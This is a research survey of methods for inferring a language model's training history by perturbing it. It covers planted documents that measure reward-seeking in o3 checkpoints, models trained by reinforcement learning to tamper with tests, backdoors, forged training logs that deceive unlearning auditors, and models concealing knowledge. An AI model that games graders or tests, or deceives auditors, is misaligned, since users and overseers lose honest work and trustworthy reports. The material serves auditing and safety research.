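The documents certainly teach the checkpoints something new, because nothing in earlier training suggested that a grader cared about double quotes. They might also teach a model to care about graders, since they describe the grader's preferences at length and present them as important. The early checkpoint controls for this because it was given the same documents. Anything the documents teach regardless of a model's past should appear in both checkpoints, so the difference between them must depend on what the later training had already changed.

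The late checkpoint might simply be better at recalling the documents as it reasons, rather than having different motives. Among the longest pieces of reasoning in the ten added task sets, about 11% mentioned a planted preference at the late checkpoint and about 1% at the early one. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly, and the gap in favour of the grader still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the added sets. The models also mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, so the filter mostly selected answers in which the model was already reasoning about the grader.

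Paying more attention to facts about graders could be part of reward-seeking. The study defines reward-seeking broadly enough to include a model that satisfies the grader only to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. The gap is good evidence that later training made o3's behaviour depend more on what the grader rewards, but it does not identify the underlying goal.

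Redwood Research also supplied two models for an independent test. It had trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that they could pass by tampering with the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader, measured for comprehensions in percentage points, was:

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

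The documents never mentioned cheating, so the models could not have learned this response from descriptions of their own tricks. But the cheating models had received more reinforcement learning than the originals. Training another copy for the same amount of time on tasks where it could not cheat would show how much of the increase came from cheating.

### When the prompt states the conflict

Højmark and colleagues also tried writing the grader's preference into the prompt, which is much simpler than fine-tuning on 9,200 documents. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not favour it consistently more than the early one. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the gap between grader and users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap between grader and leadership went from 50 to 48. When the conflict appeared in the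 higher-priority instructions that developers normally write, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint more often treated the stated conflict as a test and reasoned about the test's purpose. In a few transcripts, a model explicitly did this and then chose against the grader. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever its motives. Højmark and colleagues prefer the document method partly because it gives the order they expected, with reward-seeking rising over training. This agreement is weaker evidence because they used the expected order to judge the methods.

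Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one training run is a limitation. They also did not compare the models before and after the document training on a broad range of unrelated prompts, which could have revealed side effects. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the method works only because models have not yet learned to distrust such documents. Højmark and colleagues doubt that it will keep working on more capable models, which might notice the planted beliefs.

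In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous, because they had to revise their documents and training settings many times to get reliable results.

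### How a trait can spread without a reward of its own

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the grader never scores it. Biologists describe the same process in evolution with the Price equation, which *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives as

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of a trait an individual has and w is its fitness, or success in reproducing. A bar marks an average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait over one generation. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter. The last term covers changes between parent and offspring, such as mutations.

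*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. A model's possible answers replace individuals, and fitness becomes the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. For a fixed set of answers, the last term is zero because an answer's traits do not change when its probability changes.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. Suppose also that one round of training gives successful answers a fitness of 2 and failures a fitness of 1. The average fitness is then 1.6 for answers with the grader-reasoning trait, 1.5 for the others and 1.52 overall. The covariance between the trait and fitness is 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.2 × 1.52 = 0.016, so the trait's share rises by 0.016/1.52, or about one percentage point, even though the grader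 checked only whether answers succeeded.

In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking* gave some actions a trait that was correlated with their quality but did not affect their reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. The equation tracked these changes closely, but it does not explain why a trait is correlated with success.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. One such pressure may come from the variety of training environments, which are kinds of task with their own ways of scoring. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, leads to the hypothesis that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when a model trains in more diverse environments.

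An invented example shows why the variety of environments could matter. A model trains for 1,000 steps, divided equally among its environments. Each environment has a local trick whose odds, relative to an ordinary attempt, start at 1 to 100 and are multiplied by 1.1 with each step in that environment. The model can also work out what the grader rewards. The odds of that start at 1 to 1,000 and grow by a factor of only 1.01 per step, but they grow in every environment.

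| Environments | Steps in each | Final odds of a local trick | Final odds of working out what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 138 to 1 | 21 to 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.03 to 1 | 21 to 1 |

With ten environments, the local tricks dominate even though each is useful in only one environment, but with a hundred, none is practiced enough to dominate. In *Physics of RL* too, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very unlikely.

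This requires that practising the strategy in one environment also strengthens it in the others. A commenter on *Physics of RL* said that whether this condition holds depends on how well reward-seeking transfers compared with how easily a model learns the skills specific to each environment. Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training should favour useful general skills too.

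The o3 experiment does not test this hypothesis, because Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints that had trained for different lengths of time and did not vary the mixture of environments. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on few environments and others on many, then plant the same beliefs in each. The copies would need to start from the same weights, since *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows that the strategies a model tries at the beginning can determine which strategy training reinforces.

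## What the cases share and where they differ

Testers examined a forgotten poem, a piece of nickel and a checkpoint of o3 by applying a perturbation to each and comparing the response with that of something else that received the same perturbation.

| Case | Readings that agree | Difference underneath | Push | Response | Control | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demagnetized metals (Freedberg and Dahlberg) | zero magnetization | route to zero | increasing field | magnetization that remains | same metal, other route | another route to the same microstate |
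| Reversal curves (samples 1 and 2) | major loop | switching thresholds | partial field reversal | magnetization on the way up | materials with known grains | interactions between units |
| Sheared suspension (Paulsen and colleagues) | beads and liquid | trained amplitude | shear cycles of growing size | scatter of the beads | freshly mixed suspension | traces of the mixing step |
| Savings (Ebbinghaus) | failed recall | earlier learning | relearning | repetitions needed | new list of the same kind | practice or tiredness |
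| Copied oracle (Lee and colleagues) | next-token probabilities | earlier training on Korean | fine-tuning on Korean | speed of learning | oracle and random student | longer training in general |
| Held-out facts (Deeb and Roger) | low accuracy | facts stored or removed | retraining on other facts | accuracy on held-out facts | model never taught the birthdays | clues shared between questions |
| Training order (Yu and colleagues) | average predictions, in two pairs | order of the stages | gradient ascent | fall in probability | same stages in other orders | small differences at the start |
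| Backdoors (Hubinger and colleagues) | answers without the trigger | backdoor or none | safety training | answers with the trigger | clean model | details of how the backdoor was planted |
| Bits per label (Donoway and colleagues) | first loss, in the invented pair | skill taught earlier | labelled examples | bits absorbed | same task without the earlier skill | an easy task |
| Part of the weights (Kane and colleagues) | answers to test prompts | hidden tendency or none | fine-tuning a fraction of the weights | strength of the behaviour | clean model or unrelated behaviour | a behaviour that is easy to copy |
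| Planted beliefs (Højmark and colleagues) | answers that the grader rewards | amount of reinforcement learning | documents with opposite claims | gap in log-odds | early checkpoint | better recall of the documents |

The agreement in the second column is much closer in some cases than in others. When the match is loose, perturbing the system may reveal a difference that a more careful measurement would have shown beforehand.

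The testers also wanted to learn different things. A geologist uses reversal curves to find out what a rock contains. Deeb and Roger wanted to know whether facts were still stored in a model. Højmark and colleagues already knew the training history and wanted to know what it had changed.

### Pushes of intermediate strength

Samples 1 and 2 have the same major loop, and their curves are also identical when the field reverses at 0 or −4. Only the reversal at −2 separates them. The gap between training orders in Mutlu's networks similarly depended on the number of labelled examples, with a gap of one point at 25 per digit and almost none at 500. Kane and colleagues tried fractions from 0.1% to 100% of the weights, and the gap between models was widest at intermediate fractions.

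A perturbation is too weak if neither the tested system nor the control responds, and too strong if both do. The upper limit on its strength depends on what it contains. The limit is low for Lee and colleagues' Korean text, which would eventually teach Korean to any network, and higher for Deeb and Roger's retraining, which leaves out the tested facts.

Strength also means something different in a magnet and in a network. A weak field stays weak however long it is applied, but a network that fails to learn something new in 100 steps with 5% of its weights might learn it in 5,000. The fraction of weights is therefore a meaningful measure of strength only when the number of steps and the learning rate are also given.

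A tester who tries many strengths and reports the best one may find a gap by chance. If each of eight independent tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A gap is more convincing when it appears at several neighbouring strengths rather than one, as Kane and colleagues found for each of their five planted behaviours. A tester could also choose the strength using models with a known history, then use that same strength on the model in question.

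### From a response to a past

Two systems that respond differently to the same push must differ in their present states, apart from noise. To conclude that a particular past caused the difference, a tester needs to know how often other pasts would lead to the same response:

odds after the test = odds before × P(response | this past) / P(response | other pasts)

Suppose 95% of models that once learned a set of facts relearn them quickly, and 10% of models that never learned them also learn them quickly. If a tester starts with even odds and the model learns the facts quickly, the odds that it had learned them before are 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%. But the control group that gave the 10% may be too narrow. The model might instead have studied closely related material. If 60% of such models learn the facts quickly, then even starting odds between these two histories become only about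 1.6 to 1 in favor of earlier learning, or 61%.

A control is therefore useful to the extent that it accounts for other ways a model could come to give the same response. Plantinga and colleagues accounted for one with networks that had first learned a related language, and Lee and colleagues accounted for another with a random student. Neither control would help with a backdoor, which a model can acquire from its teacher without being trained directly on the harmful behaviour.

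A model can produce specific content without having trained on it. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, cite generative models that reproduced copyrighted material absent from their training data. They conclude that developers should guarantee a limit on how often a model gives unwanted outputs, instead of trying to make it resemble an oracle, a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. That may be the better goal for users' safety, but the same examples give anyone testing for training history a reason to check what an oracle produces before treating any output as a trace of training.

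### Forged training records

Different training data can also lead to the same weights. For example, if a model has one weight w and a loss of ½(w − x)² on a training example x, the gradient on a batch is w minus the batch average. The batches {1, 5} and {2, 4} both average 3, so a step on either moves the weight to the same place, and no later perturbation could show which batch the model saw.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, turned this into an argument about proof. Suppose a developer logs every checkpoint and the batch that led to the next one, so that an auditor can repeat the steps. If someone then asks the developer to delete an example, the developer could leave the weights alone and edit the log, replacing each batch that contained the example with another that gives almost the same step. Thudi and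 colleagues call this forging. The edited log seems to show a model that never trained on the example.

They tried this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. For each step, they drew many random batches that lacked the deleted example and kept the one whose result was closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the forged and recorded weights was about 0.000001.

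Large batches make forging easier because averages vary less than single examples. If σ² is the total variance of the step that one example would cause, the probability that a batch of b examples gives a step further than ε from the average step is at most

σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. Two batches within ε of the average are within 2ε of each other, so one can replace the other in the log. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor the log can prove unlearning, and an auditor has to verify the procedure itself.

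This calculation assumes both batches come from the same source. It shows that some pictures of digits can stand in for others, which matters when someone asks a developer to delete a single record. It gives no reason to expect that English text could reproduce the steps of training on a billion tokens of Korean. Thudi and colleagues point out that a dataset with sufficiently varied gradients could stand in for any other, but they expect such a dataset to be difficult to build.

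Later replies examined whether an auditor would notice the forgery. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, first measured how much results vary without forgery. Repeating a training step on a graphics processor gives slightly different weights each time, because the processor may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. An auditor could easily detect a forger who replaced a whole batch, because the resulting error was at least 10,000 times the largest one measured without forgery, or 100 times in bfloat16, a low-precision number format.

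Replacing one example in a large batch was harder to detect, and in bfloat16 the resulting error was sometimes no larger than the error from honest training. The auditor also has to choose a threshold for acceptable error. For the digit classifier, repeated steps on one processor differed by about 10⁻⁸, but honest steps repeated on a different type of processor could differ by 10⁻⁶. An auditor who set the threshold at 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest developer with different hardware. Suliman and colleagues describe earlier work by Baluta and colleagues, who wanted auditors to accept no error. This is possible if the auditor has the original hardware, software and random seeds, but many auditors would not have these.

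Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare forging examples are. Under certain conditions on the model and its loss, the volume of the set of examples whose gradient is within ε of a target shrinks like

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions of the data, and r is the number of directions in which changing an example hardly changes its gradient. If d − r is 10 and ε is 0.01, the factor is 10⁻¹⁰. A random search would almost never succeed, and an example built for the purpose would probably look unusual enough for an auditor to notice.

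Thudi and colleagues fix the tolerance and let the batch grow, while Dixit and colleagues fix the batch and let the tolerance shrink, so their results do not contradict each other. Which result matters more in practice depends on how precisely the auditor can repeat a training step.

The replies help an auditor who has the log, but a tester who has only a released model's weights cannot repeat any steps, so the original problem remains. Some researchers would rather create evidence during training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has developers commit to their data in advance and produce cryptographic proofs as they train, because tests after the fact have inherent limits. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes proofs of unlearning that resist forging, including forgeries that use batches of a different size. Such records could settle what a developer trained on, but not how much of it the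 weights still hold, which relearning tests are meant to measure.

### Where the magnetic comparison stops

For networks, the equivalent of saturation would be a round of training that always ended at the same weights. Training a simple model with only one best solution does this, but Mutlu's networks still differed after 50,000 identical updates. A tester could replace all the weights with random numbers, but this would erase everything the network had learned and leave only its design, whereas saturating a magnet preserves its switching thresholds.

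Relearning tests start with the network as found, so they are more like Freedberg and Dahlberg's tests on demagnetized metal than like FORC measurements. Describing them in FORC terms can mislead readers into thinking that a fine-tuning run maps a network's contents.

Networks are easier to test in one respect, because a tester can apply each push to a fresh copy, but most testers have made little use of this. One fine-tuning run gives one curve, while FORC analysis needs a family of curves that start from different turning points. The sweep by Kane and colleagues comes closest to such a family. Its runs allowed up to nine different fractions of the weights to change, with a measurement every ten steps, but all the runs on a given model started from the same state. The FORC formula separates units by comparing curves with different starting points, and nobody has derived a similar formula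 for curves that differ in the fraction of weights allowed to change.

None of the network studies in the table tested for wiping-out or congruency. Mayergoyz showed that reversal curves reveal a population of hysterons when both conditions hold.

### A reversal protocol for networks

An experiment of this kind needs something that can rise and fall like a magnetic field. One candidate is the mixture of two datasets that teach opposite answers to the same questions, such as giving distances in kilometres or in miles. Let λ set the mixture:

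loss = ½(1 + λ) × loss on A + ½(1 − λ) × loss on B

At λ = 1 the network trains only on dataset A, and at λ = −1 only on dataset B. The counterpart of magnetization, M, could be the share of answers in A's style minus the share in B's style. The protocol would then be:

1. Train the network at λ = 1 until M stops changing.
2. Lower λ to −1 in 20 equal steps, with a fixed amount of training at each value, and save a copy each time.
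3. From each copy, raise λ back to 1 by the same steps and record M at every value.
4. Apply the FORC formula with λ in place of the field.

Each copy should include the optimizer's running averages, since these are part of the state. The descent takes 20 short rounds of training and the ascents take 210. Kane and colleagues did 993 fine-tuning runs on their five planted behaviours in about 291 hours of processor time, so the amount of computation should be manageable for a model with 8 billion weights.

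To test wiping-out, a researcher could take one copy from λ = 1 straight down to −0.8, and a second copy from 1 down to −0.5, up to 0.2 and then down to −0.8. If wiping-out holds, both copies respond alike from then on. To test congruency, the researcher could move λ back and forth between −0.3 and 0.3 in two copies, one that came down from 1 and one that came up from −1. The two loops should have the same shape and size, although one may lie higher than the other.

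The biggest difficulty is telling hysteresis from delay. In the earlier example, dataset A pulls a weight towards +1 and dataset B pulls it towards −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves a tenth of the way towards λ at each step. Suppose it starts at 1 and is trained for ten steps at λ = 0, ten at λ = −1 and ten at λ = 0 again. The weight is 0.35 after the first stage at λ = 0 and −0.18 after the second, which looks like dependence on the past. With 100 steps per stage, both values are practically zero, so the difference arose only because the network was slow to catch up.

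Longer training at each value would leave true hysteresis in place. A single weight can have it if the loss is

¼(w² − 1)² − λw

This loss has one valley near w = 1 and another near w = −1. The valley near −1 disappears when λ rises above 0.385, and the valley near 1 disappears when λ falls below −0.385. Between these two values of λ, plain gradient descent with small steps leaves the weight in whichever valley it occupies, however long training lasts. The weight behaves much like a hysteron, although it also shifts slightly within each valley as λ changes, like the reversible part of a magnet's response. Researchers would have to repeat the whole protocol with two or three different training times to see which differences persist.

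Noise would be another problem. If the network switches completely from one style to the other, the values in a FORC table add up to about 1, or about 0.005 per cell if spread evenly over 210 cells. M measured from 10,000 answers has a random error of up to 0.01. Each cell combines four readings and halves the result, so its error is about the same size. Asking every copy the same questions would cancel some of this error, and smoothing would reduce it further. A few sharp peaks would be visible, but a broad distribution might not be.

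Congruency would probably not hold for networks, because they store many items in the same weights. Changing one answer shifts the point at which others change, much as one magnetic unit shifts the point at which its neighbours switch. Researchers could not then use the peaks to count separate units in the network. They might still be able to use the curves to distinguish networks with different histories, if they first measured curves for networks whose histories they knew.

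### When inspection can replace the push

A tester who can examine a network's weights or internal activity may not need to train it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a fine-tuned model with the original. They gave both models 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens. They converted this average into a list of related words. They also added the average to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answered ordinary questions, which made the answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

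An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify from these results what the model had been fine-tuned for. The test covered 33 model organisms, including models trained on false facts and one that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

| What the agent could use | Organisms whose broad purpose it identified |
|---|---|
| Activity differences and 5 prompts | 91% |
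| Activity differences and no prompts | 82% |
| 50 prompts and no activity differences | 39% |

For these models, inspection was clearly better than asking questions. But the traces depended on narrow training. Adding even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent no longer did well. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues think the models overfit to whatever all their training examples had in common. Many of the model organisms in earlier experiments had similarly narrow training, so a push that works on them may depend on a trace that ordinary training would not leave.

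Another approach is to train a tool to interpret the changes in the weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each to talk about a particular topic only when the prompt contained a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model name its own hidden topic. On the remaining 100, the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 for asking the models directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions.

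The adapter learned to name topics, but when it had to summarize news stories that a model had learned, it did little better than asking the model directly. Another adapter, trained to report the secret codes, got none of the 100 right on any of the five models tested. Fine-tuning a fraction of the weights also fails to reveal a trigger. Fine-tuning needs examples of the suspected behaviour, while the first adapter needs thousands of models with known answers but could name a topic that nobody had suspected.

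*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) shows that unlearning itself leaves traces. A classifier trained to recognize whether a model had been through unlearning was right more than 90% of the time, even on questions unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. The signal was clearer in the model's activity just before the output than in the text, according to Chen and colleagues' poster, and a classifier trained on one model also worked on others.

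The classifier may be detecting damage. *Seamless Deception* (2026) argues that some unlearning methods make a model less fluent, which would be easy to notice and may not be specific to unlearning. It also found that models prompted to conceal knowledge stayed fluent but were still recognizable. Either way, such a classifier shows that someone tried to remove information. It could flag both a model that has lost the information and one that merely withholds it, so the result doesn't replace a relearning test.

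Activation patching gets closer to that question. A researcher copies the internal activity of one model into another at a chosen layer and sees how the second model's answer changes. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, start with the original model, which knows the forget set. They replace its activity at one layer with the oracle's and measure how far the log probability of the right answer drops. They then do the same with the unlearned model's activity. The score for a fact is

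Σ drop with the unlearned model / Σ drop with the oracle

Both sums include only the layers where the oracle's activity causes a noticeable drop, and each drop in the top sum is limited to between zero and the oracle's drop for that layer. For example, if the oracle causes drops of 2 and 1 at two layers, and the unlearned model causes drops of 0.5 and 1, the score is 1.5/3, or 0.5, so about half of the stored information seems to be gone. A score of 1 would mean that the unlearned model's activity helps no more than the oracle's.

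They compared this score with 19 others, using Llama models with 1 billion weights and TOFU's invented authors. The score had a 0.971 probability of correctly ranking a model that had trained on the forget set against one that had not. They also tested its stability on 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods, by rounding the weights and by briefly training the models on the forget set again. Its stability was 0.932 out of 1. Of the measures based only on outputs, the one that did best on both qualities together had a ranking accuracy of 0.891 and a stability of 0.859.

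Patching changes a model's activations during a single answer and leaves its weights unchanged, so a tester can repeat it without making new copies of the model. But it requires both the original model and an oracle, and the oracle would already provide the control that relearning tests usually lack. The facts tested also came from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

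Inspection works best when the tester has a reference model and knows what kind of trace to expect. A perturbation test is more useful when the original model is unavailable, when training was too broad to leave an obvious trace, or when the tester cannot see inside the model. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could adapt their existing fine-tuning services to let outside auditors run these tests without access to the weights.

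In some cases, the tester also wants to know the response itself. For example, a developer who plans to release a model's weights needs to know how much fine-tuning would restore dangerous knowledge. So far, internal measurements, such as Truong's statistics and the structural measure in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, give at best a rough forecast of such responses.
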